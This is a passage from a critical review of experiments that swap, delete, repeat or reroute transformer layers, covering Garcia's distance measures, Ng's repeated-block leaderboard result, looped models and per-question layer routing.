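GPT-2-Medium has 24 layers and so 276 possible pairs. The replacement distance was below 0.10 for 98 of these pairs and below 0.05 for 18. Similar pairs clustered in layers 3 to 12, and nine of the ten closest pairs were within layers 4 to 8. Layers 4 and 5 were the closest, with a distance of 0.036. The two distances largely agreed in this model, unlike in several newer ones.

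Garcia interprets this cluster as a set of layers that do nearly the same job, but Garcia's own perplexity measurements for layers 4 and 5 suggest another explanation.

| Change to GPT-2-Medium | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Layer 5 deleted | 5.1% |
| Layer 5 replaced with a copy of layer 4 | 6.6% |
| Layer 4 deleted | 5.6% |
| Layer 4 replaced with a copy of layer 5 | 5.5% |

If one layer could perform the other's function, replacing the other with a copy of it should work clearly better than removing the other, but it doesn't. The low replacement distance may mean only that neither layer contributes much on its own.

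The two layers also have very different weights. As a separate test of whether the layers are alike, Garcia averaged their weights and put the result in both positions. This produced a KL divergence of 1.85, about 51 times the replacement distance.

### How the gap grows with training

Garcia measured both distances throughout the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using all 23 pairs of neighbouring layers in each model. Before training, replacement distance exceeded interchange distance by an average of about 0.035 in both models. By the end of training, the gap had grown, though not steadily, to 0.263 in Pythia-410M and 0.403 in Pythia-1.4B.

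Garcia favours the explanation that layers develop specialised roles, which makes them hard to copy but still easy to reorder with their neighbours. The gap probably also grows partly because the layers of an untrained model have little effect on its predictions, so neither edit can change much at first. The gap also varied widely between pairs. In the larger model the median was only 0.067, but a few pairs with gaps of up to 2.36 raised the mean.

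The models with the widest gaps encode token positions by rotating vectors inside attention, while GPT-2 adds a position vector to the input. Garcia tested whether this difference caused the gap by training two 152-million-parameter models that differed only in their position encoding. Both showed a gap between neighbouring layers. Turning off the rotation in a trained Qwen3-8B didn't remove the gap either.

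The separation between the layers mattered more. For neighbours in the two small models, interchange distance was typically 0.35 or 0.56 times replacement distance. For layers three positions apart, it was 1.16 or 1.24 times replacement distance, so exchanging the layers did more damage than overwriting one. A possible explanation comes from treating each layer's effect as a small update. Exchanging layers 3 and 6 also moves both past layers 4 and 5, which reverses the order of five pairs, whereas a replacement loses one layer's function however far apart the layers are.

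### When the two tests recommend different removals

The choice of test matters to anyone who wants to shrink a model. Garcia scored each layer by its smallest distance from any partner, removed the lowest-scoring layers, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text without retraining the model.

| Model | Layers removed | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
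| Qwen3-8B | 1 | +2.5% | +11.2% | +6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | +10.2% | +48.1% | +17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | +9.2% | +9.2% | +20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | +40.3% | +39.1% | +40.4% |

In Qwen3-8B, interchange selected layers 15, 17 and 20, while replacement selected layers 28, 31 and 32 and did worse than chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two tests also selected different layers (24 to 26 and 9 to 11) but did equally well. Both were only slightly better than random selection with three layers, but clearly better with five.

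Garcia links the contrast to the replacement distances. In Llama, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs had distances below 0.05, so even the stricter test yielded plenty of candidates. In Qwen, none of the 102 pairs tested had a distance below 0.10, and the replacement ranking contained no good candidates.

The advantage of interchange in Qwen is less clear than it looks in the table. The 10.2 percent figure comes from a version limited to layers 15 to 21, where interchange distances were low. A version that required the choices to be spread out removed layers 17, 21 and 26, and perplexity rose by 15.3 percent, not much less than with random removal. In a separate check of single layers, replacement distance predicted the damage from removal better than interchange distance did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.57. Replacement distance seems to have been a reasonable guide overall, but wrong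 about which layers were best to remove.

Garcia presents the effect of swapping two layers as an empirical predictor of the effect of deleting one, and doesn't claim to prove the link. Garcia argues that if the order of two layers doesn't matter, each layer's update hardly depends on the other, so removing the weaker layer has little effect. The example of layers that rescale separate coordinates shows that this doesn't follow.

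Small updates could explain the link, since a layer that changes the residual stream only slightly should do less damage when moved or removed. In Qwen, the first layer selected by interchange, layer 17, also had the lowest Block Influence, meaning that it changed the residual stream's direction least. But low Block Influence does not reliably show that a layer can be removed safely. In Llama, removing three layers chosen by Block Influence raised perplexity by 489.5 percent.

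Removing even layer 17 lowered Qwen's accuracy, only slightly on HellaSwag (from 74.6 to 71.4 percent) but much more on LAMBADA (from 66.2 to 49.6 percent), where the model has to produce the exact last word. Garcia didn't test mathematics, so we can't tell from these results whether layers that are easy to exchange matter for reasoning.

### Similar activations and different functions

An approach that takes less compute is to compare activations, the vectors inside the model, and treat layers as equivalent if the residual stream looks much the same after each of them. This similarity can be misleading because most of the stream after any layer was already there before it. In the two-layer example, the input (1, 1) becomes (1.1, 1) after layer A and (1.1, 1.11) after layer B. These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.999, even though the updates that produced them, (0.1, 0) and (0,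 0.11), are at right angles.

The same thing happens in real models. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found that a linear map relates the streams at successive layers almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 out of 1. The score dropped when they removed the part that each layer passes along unchanged, and they attribute this to the small size of the layers' own outputs.

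Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how much similarity addition produces by itself. They assumed that every layer adds an update of the same typical size that is unrelated to all the others. On the measure they use, the similarity between the stream after layer ℓ and the stream after a later layer m then works out as

ℓ / m

so the streams after layers 31 and 32 score 0.97 even though the last update has nothing in common with the rest.

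They combine the similarities between all depths into a single number, the effective depth. It equals 1 if the stream looks the same at every depth, and L if the streams after all L layers are unrelated. With completely unrelated updates, it comes to

2L / (L + 1)

which is always less than 2. A 32-layer model would score 1.94 even if no two of its layers did anything alike. The trained Llama 3.1 8B scored about 1.5, and the same architecture with random weights scored about 1.1. Of the 16 trained models they tested, 15 scored below the value for unrelated updates, mainly because their updates resembled one another to some extent. Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading these low scores as a sign that models leave most of their layers unused.

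Activations were also a poor guide when Garcia used them to choose which layers to remove. In Qwen3-8B, a standard measure of activation similarity selected layer 7, and removing it raised perplexity by 9.6 percent, nearly four times the increase from removing layer 17. Across single layers, the measure's rank correlation with the increase in perplexity was 0.35, well below that of either distance based on the model's output.

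## Repeating a block of layers and the claim of a reasoning circuit

Unlike the edits described so far, running some layers twice sometimes raises a model's scores without any training. One such gain in 2024 led to the most explicit claim that language models contain reasoning circuits. Other researchers have since found gains, but they disagree about which layers to repeat and which models benefit.

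### How Ng came to repeat seven layers

In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) describes two oddities that gave him the idea in late 2023. Language models could answer questions written in Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into random-looking letters and digits, and reply in the same encoding. This suggested to Ng that models work in three phases of encoding, reasoning and decoding. He later looked for these phases in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* by comparing English and Chinese sentences.

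The other oddity was Goliath-120b, which a hobbyist called Alpindale released in November 2023. Alpindale built it from two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B by alternating overlapping stretches of their layers. The first 16 layers came from one model, the next stretch started at layer 8 of the other, and the pattern continued through the remaining layers. At each join, a layer received the output of a layer that had originally been about eight positions above it, which never happens in training. Both models began as Llama 2 70B, so Goliath came close to running most of that model's layers twice. Ng was amazed that Goliath worked at all, though he didn't consider it a breakthrough.

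He then tried repetition within a single model. He described each variant by a pair of numbers (i, j): the model runs layers 0 to j − 1, goes back to layer i, and continues to the end. With nine layers, the pair (2, 7) gives

0 1 2 3 4 5 6 2 3 4 5 6 7 8

so layers 2 to 6 run twice. The 80-layer Qwen2-72B allows 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 such blocks, or 3,241 configurations with the intact model.

To test them all on two gaming graphics cards, Ng needed questions with very short answers. He wrote 16 arithmetic problems, such as the cube root of 18,228,885,506,341, which the model had to answer without writing out any steps. The second test came from EQ-Bench, where the model reads a social scene and rates how strongly a character would feel various emotions. He chose two very different skills because a block that improved both was more likely to be doing something general.

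The best pair was (45, 52), which runs layers 45 to 51 twice. Ng applied it to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and submitted the result to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, where it took first place.

### What the leaderboard measured

Ng gives the changes as percentages, which match his reported average only if they are relative to the original scores. The last column shows them converted to points.

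| Benchmark | What it tests | New score | Reported change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.6 |
| MATH, hardest level | Competition mathematics | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.9 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.5 |
| BBH | Assorted reasoning puzzles | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.2 |
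| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.7 |
| Average | | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.1 |

The strongest point in Ng's favour is that he didn't use any of these benchmarks to choose the block, so he can't have tailored it to them. But the average gain is only about one point, from a single evaluation with no error estimate, and the impressive figure for MuSR is partly due to its low starting score. As of early 2026, the top four models on the leaderboard all descended from his, but they had also been fine-tuned further, so their success isn't clear evidence for repetition.

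### The argument for indivisible circuits

Before trying blocks, Ng repeated single middle layers several times. Scores almost always fell, and the few gains were within the noise. He reasons that if each middle layer refined the answer independently, repeating any of them should help at least slightly. Since only whole blocks helped, he compares their layers to steps in a recipe, which achieve little when repeated alone. In his view, repeating the whole block lets the model process its own result again.

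He concludes that such circuits are indivisible. He wrote in a forum post, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, under the name dnhkng (2026), that repeating a single layer "does nothing" and that only blocks of about seven layers work.

Ng's best example of sharp boundaries comes from a newer model, GLM-4.7. When the repeated block started at layer 35, arithmetic improved only for end positions 43 to 46 in his notation, and got worse again after 46. He takes these limits as the edges of a circuit.

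The first step of the argument is doubtful, because single layers could fail this test whether or not they are steps in a recipe. A layer can make a useful refinement once and overshoot if it runs again immediately. Sun and colleagues' experiments with copied layers, described earlier, showed that repeating one layer can push the residual stream out of the range that later layers can handle.

Ng's own maps also don't fit the idea of a general reasoning circuit well. In Qwen2-72B, repeating a block improved arithmetic almost wherever the block started, as long as it ended before about layer 60, so the useful layers didn't form a sharply bounded unit. The region in GLM-4.7 did have sharp boundaries, but repeating it helped only with arithmetic, and no similar region appeared for the emotional questions. In smaller models, Ng could improve one skill only by making another worse, and he never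 found a block that helped generally. He suggests that large models have more room to separate reasoning from other functions.

### One layer provides most of the gain

In 2026 Ng repeated the search on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, as *LLM Neuroanatomy II* describes. He scanned all the blocks, tried combinations of blocks, and ran each single layer two to eight times. He then retested 397 of the most promising configurations on larger test sets, with 120 arithmetic problems and 139 emotional scenes. Four of them offered the best trade-off between score and size. The gains are on scales from 0 to 1.

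| Layers repeated | Arithmetic | Emotional judgement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | +0.0179 | +0.0945 | +0.1124 |
| 31–33 | +0.0207 | +0.0972 | +0.1179 |
| 30–34 | +0.0279 | +0.0979 | +0.1257 |
| 26–33 | +0.0279 | +0.1009 | +0.1288 |

Repeating layer 33 alone gives 87 percent of the best total. Ng thinks the circuit hypothesis predicts this, with a core unit around layers 30 to 34 and some helpful context on either side. But the original argument depended on single-layer repeats having almost no effect. If repeating one layer provides nearly the whole gain, the result no longer suggests a process with several indispensable steps.

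Layer 33 could contain a small circuit of its own, since even one layer has an attention step followed by thousands of neurons. If so, we can't infer from the size of the best block how many layers a circuit needs. The arithmetic gain is larger for a block of five layers than for one layer, but only by 0.01, which is equivalent to little more than one correct answer out of 120.

The results also cast doubt on the small probes. When Ng repeated single layers on the original 16 scenes, none raised the emotional score by more than 0.0131. On the larger set, repeating layer 33 raised it by 0.0945. Either the 16 scenes missed almost all of the effect, or the two sets measure somewhat different things. The earlier finding that single layers don't help came from probes of the same kind, so it may have been wrong from the start.

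### Replications that point to different layers

A programmer who posts as xlayn tried Ng's method in *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training* (2026). Running layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B twice raised the score on logical deduction from 0.22 to 0.76. Scores also rose on GSM8K (0.48 to 0.64) and on MBPP's short programming tasks (0.72 to 0.78). According to the post, the circuits are three or four layers long, and shifting the repeated block by one layer eliminates or reverses the effect.

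Each benchmark had only 50 questions. The model answered 27 more logical deduction questions correctly, which is far too many to be chance. The gains of eight on GSM8K and three on MBPP could be chance. The post states that nothing got worse, but xlayn later reported that a fuller run raised GSM8K scores and slightly lowered the others. Running the block four times did worse than running it twice.

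In *CircuitProbe*, Panuganti tried to predict which blocks are worth repeating without testing them all. His method runs a few texts through the model and measures how much each layer changes the residual stream. One score is high where these changes become steady after fluctuating in the first layers. The other is high where the changes are unusually large and vary from text to text. In nine models, the top blocks on the first score were about 10 to 25 percent of the way through the model, and those on the second were in the last 15 percent. Panuganti calls both kinds reasoning circuits.

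Ng found his best blocks in the middle, not at either of these locations. Westerhoff and colleagues followed up Ng's report and also found the best block in the middle of Qwen3-8B, where repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro.

| Source | Model | Repeated layers | Position of the first one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Qwen2-72B | 45–51 of 80 | 56% |
| *LLM Neuroanatomy II* | Qwen3.5-27B | 26–33 of 64 | 41% |
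| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 18–22 of 36 | 50% |
| *CircuitProbe* | Qwen2.5-7B | 3–5 of 28 | 11% |
| *CircuitProbe* | Mistral 7B | 2–4 of 32 | 6% |

The different models could explain some of the disagreement. But Panuganti's method always returns a best block for each score, so finding both kinds in all nine models doesn't show that both exist. He also duplicated layers in only a few of these models. His sweeps of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B moved the block five layers at a time, so they couldn't test his claim that shifting a block by one layer removes the benefit. The predicted locations were the same for reasoning texts as for general ones, and the same in English, Hindi, Chinese and French. That would fit a general reasoning circuit, but we would also expect it if the method detects where a model finishes reading its input.

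Panuganti then measured the effect of model size on 250 questions, 100 from GSM8K and 150 from BBH.

| Model | Parameters | Original | With repeated layers | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral | 7.2 billion | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
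| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 billion | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

Panuganti concludes that repetition helps models up to about 3 billion parameters and harms those of 7 billion or more. Ng reports the opposite tendency, with the clearest benefit in the largest model. Panuganti gives no significance tests, and with 250 questions each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so most of the changes in the Qwen family could be noise. The original scores are also odd, because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen beats versions two and five times its size. Panuganti counted an answer as correct if the model's output contained the expected text, so the scores may depend more on answering style than on ability.

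### Selection, answer format and calibration

A search through thousands of configurations will find some that look good by luck. If 3,240 variants differed from the original only by independent random errors, the best would typically score about 3.5 standard deviations above it. Neighbouring blocks share most of their layers, so their errors aren't independent and the real figure is lower. The gain from luck can still be large when a score depends on only 16 questions.

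Ng's search of Qwen3.5-27B illustrates the problem. The best configuration gained 0.2397 on the small probes, while nothing he retested gained more than 0.1288 on the larger sets. Selection should cause some drop, but the sets also differ in difficulty, so luck may not account for all of it. A clear gain remained on the larger sets, so selection can't explain the whole improvement.

Small probes can also favour the wrong block. In Mistral 7B, repeating layers 2 to 4 raised the score on Panuganti's reasoning probe from 29.4 to 70.6 percent but lowered the score on the 250-question test by 5.6 points. Every percentage he gives for that probe is a multiple of 1/17, so it probably had 17 questions, and the gain would be seven more correct answers.

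Repeating layers might also improve how a model presents an answer rather than how it reasons. The logical-deduction task offers five options, so the intact Devstral's score of 0.22 is about what guessing would give. But the same model solved nearly half of the GSM8K problems and 72 percent of the programming tasks. It may have reached many of the correct deductions but failed to write them in the form the scoring program expected, in which case the repeated layers could have fixed the format.

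The same doubt applies to Ng's arithmetic score. He noticed that models often got a long number almost right but dropped the last digit or added a stray character. His scoring gave partial credit for close answers, deducted a seventh of the mark when one of seven digits was missing, and gave zero when the program couldn't read the answer as a number. On a 16-question probe, fixing one unreadable answer can raise the average by 0.06. The leaderboard result suggests that better formatting doesn't fully explain the gains in Qwen2-72B, since the model got worse at following instructions while improving on MATH and MuSR.

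One commenter on xlayn's post proposed that repetition merely disrupts something that interferes with reasoning, perhaps a habit the model learned in later training. To test this, researchers could skip the same layers instead of repeating them. Skipping them should lower the score if they help with reasoning, and might raise it if they interfere.

Repetition can also change calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Fine-tuned models tend to put too much probability on their top-ranked token, and spreading the probabilities more evenly lowers perplexity even if the ranking of tokens stays the same. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, found that repeating one block of layers lowered the perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B by 17.1 percent. Raising the original model's temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, lowered it by 27.4 percent.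 With each version at its best temperature, the model with repeated layers had 12.2 percent higher perplexity than the original. It also scored 59.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 68.2 percent for the original.

### Repeating a block at reduced strength

Many later experiments don't run the layers twice in Ng's sense. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found that plain repetition usually harms a model, and they traced this to the size of the total update. If a block turns x into x + F(x), running it twice gives

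x + F(x) + F(x + F(x))

which is roughly twice the change that the later layers learned to expect. In the simplest version of their remedy, each of two passes adds only half the update:

x + ½F(x) + ½F(x + ½F(x))

If F(x) were the same for every input, this would equal a single normal pass, so any benefit must come from recalculating the update halfway. The method treats a block as one large step and replaces it with smaller steps towards the same destination. This resembles gradual refinement more than running a complete procedure a second time.

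The largest gain was 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Across 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 changed by less than that, and the other 6 got worse. Chen and colleagues describe these results both as coming from one fixed recipe and as the best configuration for each model family, so selection may have inflated the gains. On a 30-billion-parameter model whose configuration they fixed in advance, gains on eight benchmarks ranged from 0.2 to 1.1 points. The method helped most on multiple-choice tests that demand a lot of knowledge, which we would not expect if the repeated layers were a reasoning circuit.

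In the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, looping one middle layer this way raised the average over 16 tasks by 0.18 points, looping four raised it by 0.55, and looping six lowered it by 0.82. In models that use all their weights for every token, repeating the block as a whole gave broadly similar quality to running each layer several times before moving on. This is evidence against a four-layer unit that carries out steps in a set order, which the gain from looping four layers could otherwise suggest, because changing the order of such steps should affect quality.

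### A comparison with equal parameters and equal compute

In October 2026, Sukthanker and Cameron asked whether adding a loop, a block that runs more than once for each token, is worth its cost. If a model has N layers and runs m of them a second time, each token costs about

(N + m) / N

times as much. Repeating nine layers of a 36-layer model raises the cost by a quarter. A loop has to pass two tests. In the equal-parameter test, it must beat the same model without the loop, with identical training if there was any. It must then beat the best way of spending the same compute without a loop, such as letting the model write longer answers.

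They used Chen and colleagues' reduced-strength method on Qwen3-8B without retraining it. They chose the block using a perplexity measure corrected for calibration, so benchmark answers didn't influence the choice. For the Qwen3.5 models, they trained versions with and without a plain loop on 100 million tokens of written reasoning. The table shows the results of the equal-parameter test, where p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the loop had no effect.

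| Model | Test | Without loop | With loop | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no training | GSM8K | 89.4% | 91.4% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, no training | MATH-500 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, trained | Average of both | 44.2% | 48.3% | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | Average of both | 82.7% | 82.3% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | Average of both | 86.5% | 85.9% | 0.21 |

The result for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a small benefit remains plausible. Other loops, found by searching, did significantly improve GSM8K and MMLU-Pro scores, but the best of these made the model 1.8 times slower. The unmodified Qwen3-14B ran faster than this looped model and scored higher on MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, though not on GSM8K. Loops without training made little difference in the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and raised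 scores by 0.4 to 1.7 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. Neither Ng's size trend nor Panuganti's fits this pattern.

When Sukthanker and Cameron ran seven middle layers of Qwen3-8B twice at full strength, MATH-500 accuracy fell from 76.3 to 54.0 percent. They say reuse is safe because of the reduced strength, not the repetition. This shows that Ng's method doesn't work for every central block, but it doesn't refute his result in a model nine times as large.

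Only the 0.8-billion-parameter model also passed the equal-compute test, scoring 48.0 percent against 45.1 percent for the best alternative that used no more compute. Part of its advantage came from finishing answers, since small reasoning models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. When Sukthanker and Cameron forced the unlooped model to stop reasoning shortly before the limit and write an answer, its score rose from about 44 to 54 percent, higher than the looped model's score without this rule. When both models followed the rule, the looped model still led by 57.3 to 54.8 percent at equal compute. The remaining lead came from GSM8K, and the difference on MATH-500 was not significant.

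Easy benchmarks don't explain why the larger models failed to benefit from the loop. Sukthanker and Cameron found that, after longer training, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7 percent with or without the loop on five benchmarks, including the AIME competition and GPQA. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 67.6 percent, so the smaller model had room to improve.

The location of the loop also mattered less than the idea of a special block suggests. Without training, looping a seven-layer window in Qwen3-8B ruined the model if the window started in the first seven layers and helped if it started anywhere from layer 8 to 16. This region is broad and lacks the sharp edges that xlayn and Panuganti describe. After 33 million tokens of training with the loop in place, the carefully chosen location was no longer clearly better than other positions or a random arrangement on the three main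 benchmarks, though it did significantly beat the random arrangement in further tests.

### Models trained to loop or grown in depth

Repeating a block works better if the model has been trained to use the repetition. Sukthanker and Cameron cite Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that was trained this way from the start on 800 billion tokens and becomes more accurate with extra passes. Ouro, a family of looped models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, performs comparably to ordinary models several times its size. A smaller experiment by Sukthanker and Cameron suggests that these gains take a lot of training. Their looped model with 113 million parameters reached a slightly lower prediction loss than its ordinary counterpart (3.289 against 3.308), but an ordinary model given the same training compute as the looped one reached 3.250.

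*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compares looped models with depth-grown ones, whose added layers start as copies of middle layers. These copies can become different from each other as training continues, whereas a looped model uses the same weights on every pass through the loop. The researchers tested both kinds of model on what they call reasoning primitives, such as copying words or finding the value of c after a = 3, b = 8, c = a. All the models in the table have the same layer width.

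| Model | Distinct layers | Layers run per token | Reasoning primitives | Mathematical word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 34.6% | 13.6% |
| Depth-grown | 24 | 24 | 48.0% | 18.2% |
| Ordinary, shallow | 12 | 12 | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Looped, 12 layers twice | 12 | 24 | 41.2% | 3.3% |
| Ordinary, very shallow | 4 | 4 | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Looped, 4 layers six times | 4 | 24 | 33.8% | 3.4% |

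Looping doubled the four-layer model's score on the primitives. The twelve-layer model also improved on them and beat the full 24-layer model, but it did worse on word problems, so better performance on simple steps didn't always carry over to full problems. The depth-grown model improved on both the primitives and the word problems.

Kapl and colleagues also took trained models and repeated four middle layers without further training. This as much as doubled the depth-grown models' accuracy at copying real words, although they had never looped in training. The ordinary model rarely benefited. The grown models' blocks of layers began as copies of one another, so repeating one probably resembles the next stage of an already repetitive process. Accuracy usually peaked at two extra passes and often fell with more.

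*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that a block of layers can work as a unit. In a 28-layer model, looping layers 9 to 17 as a block, for 55 layer passes in total, raised accuracy on longer reasoning problems from 69.95 to 78.70 percent. Looping layers one at a time to the same total gained only 0.8 to 1.7 points in eight variants, although it moved the internal vectors further in the cases measured. So the order in which layers repeat can matter a lot, as Ng's recipe requires. Looping layers 10 to 16 gained almost as much, however, so the block's edges weren't sharp. In Chen and colleagues' ordinary models, order made no such difference, which suggests that training with loops creates the unit rather than revealing one that every model has.

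Transformers can therefore learn computation that is useful to run again on its own output, and the training method strongly affects whether they do. This computation isn't necessarily general, or even reasoning, because a block that helps a model copy words more reliably is reusable too. A general procedure also doesn't have to benefit from repetition. For example, a procedure that sorts any list correctly is general, but running it again on the sorted list changes nothing.

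## Choosing a different route through the layers for each question

Ng repeated the same block for every question. A more flexible approach is to choose layers for each question separately, skipping some and repeating others. Searches of this kind have found layer sequences that correct many of a model's wrong answers. But the searches used the known answers to decide which sequences worked, so some of these corrections are probably luck.

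### A library of layers

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, treat the layers of a trained model as a library of functions that can run in many sequences, or routes. In a model with seven layers, numbered 0 to 6, the normal route is 0 1 2 3 4 5 6. The route

0 1 2 3 2 3 4 6

skips layer 5 and runs the block 2–3 twice. The weights stay frozen, and a route is valid for a question if the model answers correctly when it follows that route. The researchers first called this chain-of-layers, or CoLa. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, a follow-up for the machine-learning conference ICML, renamed it program-of-layers.

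There are far too many routes to test them all, so the search can only skip a block of up to four neighbouring layers or run such a block several times. It explores combinations of these edits with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up sequences of edits and spends most of its tries on the promising ones.

Both papers leave many details unspecified. Westerhoff and colleagues reconstructed the search and illustrate one try on a seven-layer model roughly as follows.

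1. The search has already tested four routes on the question, each with one edit.
2. It scores the four and picks the best, for example the route that skips layer 5.
3. It adds a second edit at random, here repeating the block 2–3, which gives the route shown above.
4. It runs the model on the question along this route. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the known right answer and 0 if it doesn't.
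5. It adds the reward to the records of the new route and of the routes it grew from, then begins the next try.

The score in step 2 is

average reward + √2 × √(ln V / v) − 5 × (layers run / layers in the model)

where V is the number of tries so far and v is the number that went through this route. The middle term favours routes that the search has rarely tried, and the last term favours short ones. After four tries, one per route, the route without layer 5 scores 0 + 1.67 − 4.29 = −2.62 if its answer was wrong. A route that only repeats the block 2–3 scores 1 + 1.67 − 6.43 = −3.76 even if its answer was right. In such a small model the length penalty outweighs a correct answer. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, a correct answer is worth about seven layers.

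### Routes that turn wrong answers into right ones

In 2025 Li and colleagues allowed 200 tries per question. They tested six models from the Llama 3 and OLMoE families on ARC's science questions and on DART-Math, a set of math problems that they divided into five difficulty levels. They found a shorter valid route for more than 75 percent of the questions that a model already answered correctly, and a valid route for more than 60 percent of those it had got wrong.

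In the 2026 paper, four models were told to give only the final answer, so they were not supposed to reason in writing. Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the study in September 2026 with the same four models and two more, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B. They ran their own version of the search on 10,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K. The table shows the share of problems for which Qwen3-8B had at least one valid route. The two studies used different problems and prompts, so only the patterns are comparable.

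| Study | Level | Normal route | Skips only | Repeats only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Easiest | 42.3% | 67.1% | 70.3% | 92.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Hardest | 8.6% | 18.7% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Easiest | 48.6% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Hardest | 11.2% | 25.1% | 40.4% | 46.7% |

In the reproduction, repeats alone scored higher than skips alone, and the combination scored higher than both, on every model at every level. The combination's lead is less informative than it sounds, because Westerhoff and colleagues counted a problem as solved by the combination if any route worked, including routes with only skips or only repeats. Its score therefore could not have been lower than the others.

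They also confirmed that many questions need fewer layers than the model has. In five of the six models, most solved problems had a valid route shorter than the normal one. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, the hardest problems needed the longest routes.

Harder problems also needed repeats more often in five of the six models, though the rise was very small in one of them. In Qwen3-8B, the share of solvable problems that needed repeats rose by about 30 points from the easiest level to the hardest. Much of this may only reflect how often the intact model fails, because a problem that the normal route solves needs no repeats. Among the solvable training problems, the share that the normal route got wrong rose by nearly the same amount, from 45 to 76 percent. Some of the trend remains under a stricter count from the table. Of the problems with any valid route, 25 percent at the easiest level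 and 46 percent at the hardest had no valid route without repeats.

The two studies disagree about how long the edited blocks are. Li and colleagues reported that 57.7 percent of the blocks in valid routes were single layers. Westerhoff and colleagues found 21 to 46 percent with their own search, but 70 to 81 percent with the search code that Li and colleagues later released. Block length therefore depends heavily on the search method, so it is a poor guide to the size of any functional unit in the model.

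### The router and the answer format

A search that needs the right answer can't help with a new question, so Li and colleagues trained a router, a small network that takes the question as input and predicts a whole route at once. The router isn't given the answer, so the first route it predicts is a much better test of the idea than the search.

The router raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on the easiest problems from 48.9 to 54.6 percent. But the 48.9 percent comes from answers sampled from the model's probabilities, and the model scored 51.1 percent when it always chose the most probable token.

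The router, trained only on mathematics, also raised most scores on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, in subjects from law to biology. The paper's comparison with MindSkip, an older method that only skips layers, suggests that these gains are not evidence of a general procedure. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the router raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 19.5 to 40.1 percent, and MindSkip raised it to 40.4 percent. But MindSkip also cut the model's score on simple word problems from 78.4 to 9.0 percent, so it is unlikely to have made the model better at mathematics. Both gains may come from how the model chooses among lettered options.

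Westerhoff and colleagues could not reproduce a router that picks better routes. They used their own search, problems and prompt, and the router's first choice was the normal route for every test question on every model. They trace this to the training examples, in which 80 to 90 percent of the labels were to keep a block unchanged. The useful edits were spread over many layers, so the router learned the average choice, which was to leave every block unchanged.

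They then ran the released search with the original prompt on their best reconstruction of the original problems. This time the router gained, but only on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B, and not in every run. Both models had trouble with the prompt, which called for a boxed answer and used the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. Qwen3-8B often copied the placeholder instead of filling it in. Qwen2.5-3B usually started reasoning and reached the 50-token limit before it gave a boxed answer.

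With this prompt, the intact Qwen2.5-3B solved 0.9 percent of the easiest problems. The router added 1 to 7 points, depending on the run, while a single fixed route for all problems added 34 to 43. Adding one worked example to the prompt ("What is 1+1?") raised the intact model's score to 54.2 percent, and after that neither the router nor a fixed route helped. On both models, all the gains came from problems where the intact model's answer had been unusable.

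Format repair also explains why a fixed route helped Qwen3-32B in the main experiment. On the hardest problems, the route raised accuracy from 5.6 to 12.6 percent by getting the model to answer within the 50-token limit. The intact model reached 37.0 percent when it could write up to 1,024 tokens.

Li and colleagues also reported gains for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen1.5-MoE, which had no such trouble with the format. Westerhoff and colleagues could not reproduce or explain these gains.

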